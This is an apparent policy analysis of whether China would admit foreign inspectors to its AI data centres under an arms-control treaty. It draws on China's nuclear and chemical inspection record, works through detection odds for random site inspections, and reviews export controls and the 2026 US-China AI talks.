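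A broader objection is that AI capabilities are hard to measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count or measure. It adds that an inspector may need to be as capable as an AI system to judge what it can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that methods for examining the inside of AI models do not yet meet this standard.

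This objection is convincing against a treaty that bans dangerous capabilities. It matters less for a treaty that limits the size of training runs, because chips, electricity and time are physical quantities. According to the 2025 review, Mauricio Baker similarly argued in 2023 that AI verification could be about as manageable as nuclear verification if it concentrated on chips. But limits on computing are only a rough substitute for limits on danger. As methods become more efficient, developers can produce the same capability with fewer chips, so a limit that was adequate one year may be too generous a few years later. Nuclear inspectors have this problem to a much smaller degree, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly.

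Secrecy complicates inspections at both enrichment plants and AI data centres. Inspectors can sample an enrichment plant's product without learning how the centrifuges work. But a data centre's product is a trained model, which is itself secret, as are the code and data used to make it. Any method that lets inspectors confirm what a company trained could also help a rival steal it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose running the tests on a computer that both sides have checked, which would release only a brief result, such as whether the model complied.

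### Why it matters who chooses the sites

Suppose a country has 100 large data centres, and one is secretly training a banned model. Assume at first that the training continues throughout the period and that inspectors always detect it when they visit that data centre.

Suppose a government has 100 AI data centres and accepts an arrangement like China's nuclear agreement. It might offer 30 sites, from which inspectors would choose two. If it planned to cheat, it would use one of the 70 sites it had not offered. Inspectors would not find the violation there, however good their sensors were or however long inspections continued.

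Now suppose the country must declare all 100 sites, and inspectors visit 20 of them at random each year. The chance that they visit the violating site is 20% in one year. Over three years it is:

*1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 49%*

It is optimistic to assume that a visit always reveals the violation. If each visit has only a 50% chance of doing so, the figures fall to 10% and 27%. If the banned run lasts three months of each year and leaves no trace afterwards, inspectors have to visit the right site during those three months, so their chance of detecting it is 5% a year.

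| Arrangement | Chance of detection in one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sites offered, 2 inspected, violation at an unlisted site | 0% | 0% |
| 100 declared, 20 inspected at random | 20% | 49% |
| The same, but a visit detects the violation half the time | 10% | 27% |
| The same, but visits detect only a run in progress, lasting three months a year | 5% | 14% |

Even a 20% risk of being caught might deter a government if the consequences would be severe. A treaty could raise that risk by requiring permanent monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would make countries accept continuous on-site checks of chip use at all declared clusters. This would also solve the timing problem, but it is far more intrusive than anything in China's nuclear agreement.

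Randomly selecting declared sites for inspection does not help find a site that the government never declares. Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail as developers need fewer chips. They say satellites can reliably identify data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI had located buildings housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large and visible sites.

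Epoch traced most of the chips to a company, but it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. If each is treated as equal to an H100, they would fill:

*1,120,000 ÷ 10,000 = 112 sites*

Each of these would be about the size at which satellite detection starts to become unreliable. Their owners may well be ordinary companies with nothing to hide, but inspectors would still need sales records, electricity data or intelligence to be confident that China's list was complete. Most verification proposals allow for this problem. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

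### What can the nuclear record tell us?

The enrichment plant in Shaanxi is the best evidence that China might accept inspectors in AI data centres. Like a data centre, the plant could be used for civilian or military purposes, and China accepted inspectors there under a method that protected the plant's secret technology.

But that technology was Russian, whereas the weights and training methods in a leading Chinese data centre would belong to a Chinese company and might be among the country's most valuable commercial secrets. The example shows that Chinese officials can work out a technical compromise, but it is weak evidence of whether they would want one where China had more to lose.

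China's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1989, through several crises in relations with the United States. This suggests that China may be a reliable partner in agreements that place little burden on it. The record is weaker evidence about more burdensome agreements, because China has seldom had a strong reason to leave this one. China did abandon a voluntary commitment to publish its civilian plutonium holdings, just as the subject was becoming more sensitive.

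China has also accepted monitoring equipment under a treaty to ban nuclear tests, which it has signed but not ratified. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country has undertaken to build 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory, and that only one station, in Beijing, remains unbuilt. This is a useful precedent for permanent sensors, but the stations detect signs of explosions from far away and need not be inside a secret facility, so hosting them is easier than letting foreigners attach sensors to a company's computers.

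Under a voluntary arrangement, China would probably insist on choosing which data centres are inspected, but it might let inspectors choose under a treaty that gave every country the same duties. Sceptics doubt this because China chose which of its nuclear sites to open to inspection, although the nuclear treaty system gives all five nuclear-weapon states that freedom. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives it to no country, and under that convention China lets international inspectors choose which chemical plants to inspect on its territory.

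The design of an AI treaty could therefore matter more than China's general attitude to inspectors. If governments copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they might give the leading AI powers the special status that nuclear-weapon states have. China and the United States could then choose which data centres to open, while other countries accepted full inspection. China might find this attractive, but it would limit inspectors' access in the two countries where they were most needed.

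Sceptics could also argue that China listed nuclear plants for IAEA safeguards mainly because foreign suppliers asked it to. If so, it would have little reason to open a data centre full of Chinese chips. The pebble-bed reactors are at most a partial exception, because China may have hoped to export them. On this evidence, China is more likely to admit inspectors when it gets something in return.

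The strongest reason for doubt is that nuclear inspection has burdened China so little. Accepting a few inspectors at two facilities does not show that China would accept them throughout a strategic industry. Inspection of data centres could expose trade secrets, reveal how much computing power China has, and enforce limits on a technology in which China is trying to catch up with the United States. The chemical industry is a somewhat better test, but the stakes there are also much lower than in AI.

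### What China has said about AI

Chinese AI policy supports international cooperation in general terms, but the main documents do not propose foreign inspection. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in July 2025, calls for safety testing, sharing information about threats, and a central role for the United Nations. Governments could do all of this without letting inspectors into data centres. The plan is evidence that China wants a say in international rules, and that it would probably prefer a United Nations body to one run by the United States and its allies.

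The November 2025 arms control white paper from China's State Council Information Office discusses AI mainly as a military technology, and calls for governments to act prudently and keep weapons under human control. Its annex of arms control treaties that China has joined lists the two IAEA agreements and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but nothing on AI. The absence of AI from the list is weak evidence of reluctance to accept inspectors, since there was no AI treaty with an inspection system for China to join.

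A second annex lists Chinese laws and regulations on non-proliferation, with separate rules for nuclear material and controlled chemicals but none specifically for AI. Before admitting inspectors to data centres, China would probably need rules like the chemical ones, which tell companies what to declare and officials how to receive foreign teams. New rules of this kind could therefore be an early sign that China was preparing to accept inspections.

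In its April 2026 treaty report, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs ties verification to specific treaties and rejects a single template for all of them. The passage concerns nuclear disarmament and is not a statement of Chinese policy on AI. But if Chinese officials applied the same reasoning to data centres, they would want to agree on the rules before discussing inspectors. Many researchers would prefer to develop inspection methods first, so that governments know which rules they could enforce.

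These positions are partly compatible. The ministry says in the same passage that China supports technical research on disarmament verification and has studied verification methods for many years. China might therefore join research on AI verification while refusing to promise that anyone could use the results in China.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In September 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, met in Venice and called for research into how countries could check each other's claims about AI safety. They suggested that these methods might eventually be used to check declarations of large training runs. Participants at a further meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 called for verifiable international limits on dangerous AI behaviour.

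These statements show that prominent Chinese scientists take verification seriously. That could matter later, because Chinese officials can consult experts on AI from the start, which they could not do with nuclear safeguards. But the scientists signed as individuals, so their support for research does not commit the Chinese government. It is also not a detailed proposal for inspectors on Chinese soil.

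The clearest evidence of resistance comes from a dispute over Nvidia chips. In 2025 American lawmakers proposed that exporters build location tracking into advanced chips so that the United States could detect smuggling to China. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained hidden features that would allow tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

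The dispute makes it unlikely that China would accept checks that relied on security features inside American chips. But China's regulator was objecting to a possible tool of American export control, not to a jointly designed inspection system. China might be more willing to accept a sensor outside the chip that measures electric current, particularly if Chinese engineers could take apart a sensor of the same model. American inspectors would likewise have little reason to trust a record produced by a Chinese chip, so external devices that both sides could examine might be the only practical choice.

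### Export-controlled chips make inspection less welcome

An inspector counting the chips in a Chinese data centre might find some that US law bars anyone from selling to China. The serial numbers could help the United States trace the supplier and cut off the supply. The data centre's operator might then face sanctions, and other Chinese companies would lose the same source. An operator with such chips would therefore have a reason to keep inspectors out even if it had no plans to train a banned model.

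An agreement could reduce this problem by forbidding inspectors to share serial numbers, or by promising not to punish anyone for chips installed before a certain date. Baker and colleagues say a register of individual chips would help inspectors but is not strictly necessary. They also regard chip ownership as less sensitive than chip use, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But the American government would have to give up useful intelligence about smuggling, and China would have to believe that it had done so.

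China already connects arms control with trade restrictions. In its April 2026 report, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that governments should not use non-proliferation as a "decoupling" tool to justify export controls and sanctions. The ministry was writing about science and technology in general, but Chinese officials could easily make the same complaint about an inspection system that helped the United States enforce its chip controls.

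Export controls could also become part of a bargain. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used advanced chips, it might replace some blanket bans with narrower limits. This would give Chinese companies better chips and American companies more customers. It would resemble what happened in the 1980s, when China moved closer to the non-proliferation system while trying to buy foreign reactors.

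American policy was moving the other way in late 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. President Donald Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That prospect gives China little incentive to open a data centre to inspectors now, and the incentive will weaken as China's own chips improve.

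The rules also show that inspecting only Chinese territory would leave a gap. A Chinese company could train a model on rented chips in Malaysia, which inspectors in China would never see. A useful treaty would have to include the countries where Chinese companies rent computing, or require the companies to declare what they rent abroad.

### Would the United States admit inspectors?

China would almost certainly demand equal access to American data centres, and the United States might well refuse. American companies hold many of the most valuable AI models, so they could lose a great deal if an inspector stole weights or training methods. They would worry especially about inspectors from China. An international agency could exclude Chinese nationals from inspections in the United States and American nationals from inspections in China, but companies might still fear that someone on the team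 would pass information on.

American industry has resisted inspectors for this reason before. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. The paper places trial inspections of data centres late in the process, after countries have learned to share information, and notes that the IAEA took 13 years to produce its standard inspection agreement.

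Companies accept some outside scrutiny if they trust the method. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used secure computing to run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. A test by a friendly government on terms the company accepts is much easier to arrange than an inspection by a rival. The 2025 draft treaty notes that American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. This shows that an industry can operate under continuous monitoring, at least by its own government.

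Military and intelligence agencies would probably object too, because they use AI and would not want foreigners to learn how. The United States would likely ask for a national-security exclusion like the one in its nuclear Additional Protocol, and China would then want the same. In the example with 100 sites, if each government could close ten of them without giving a reason, ordinary inspections would never find a violation at one of those ten. Managed access might be better, as long as inspectors could still attach sensors or count chips in the closed areas.

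EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. If this remains American policy, China can publicly support cooperation without deciding whether it would accept inspectors. Its willingness would become clear only if the United States seriously offered to open its own data centres to inspectors.

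### What the US–China talks have produced

China and the United States are talking about AI risks, but the topics they have announced do not include inspection. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. China welcomed the talks, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

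Describing American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help them agree on what a safe model is, which they would need to do before inspectors could check for one. But each country could test its own models and tell the other only what it chose to.

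A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement covered who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. Such reporting would help prepare for verification, because inspectors need company records to check, but it would not give foreigners the right to see those records.

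Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, was less hopeful. He said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both countries therefore have a reason to resist limits, since American officials may not want to give up their lead and Chinese officials may suspect that a limit would make it permanent.

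Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", though it is unclear what these would require.

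The military promise goes further than the November 2024 statement by the Chinese and American leaders that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise would be very difficult to verify. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre and perhaps detect a large training run, but could not tell whether a Chinese or American officer, rather than an AI system, would approve a missile strike months later.

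Joint research would be a more modest next step. China and the United States could model it on their nuclear security centre in Beijing, which trains people to protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the two countries organised more than 300 nuclear security events through the centre in ten years, with over 12,000 participants. At a similar centre, engineers from both countries could test current sensors and tamper-proof cameras on chips bought for the purpose, without entering a working data centre.
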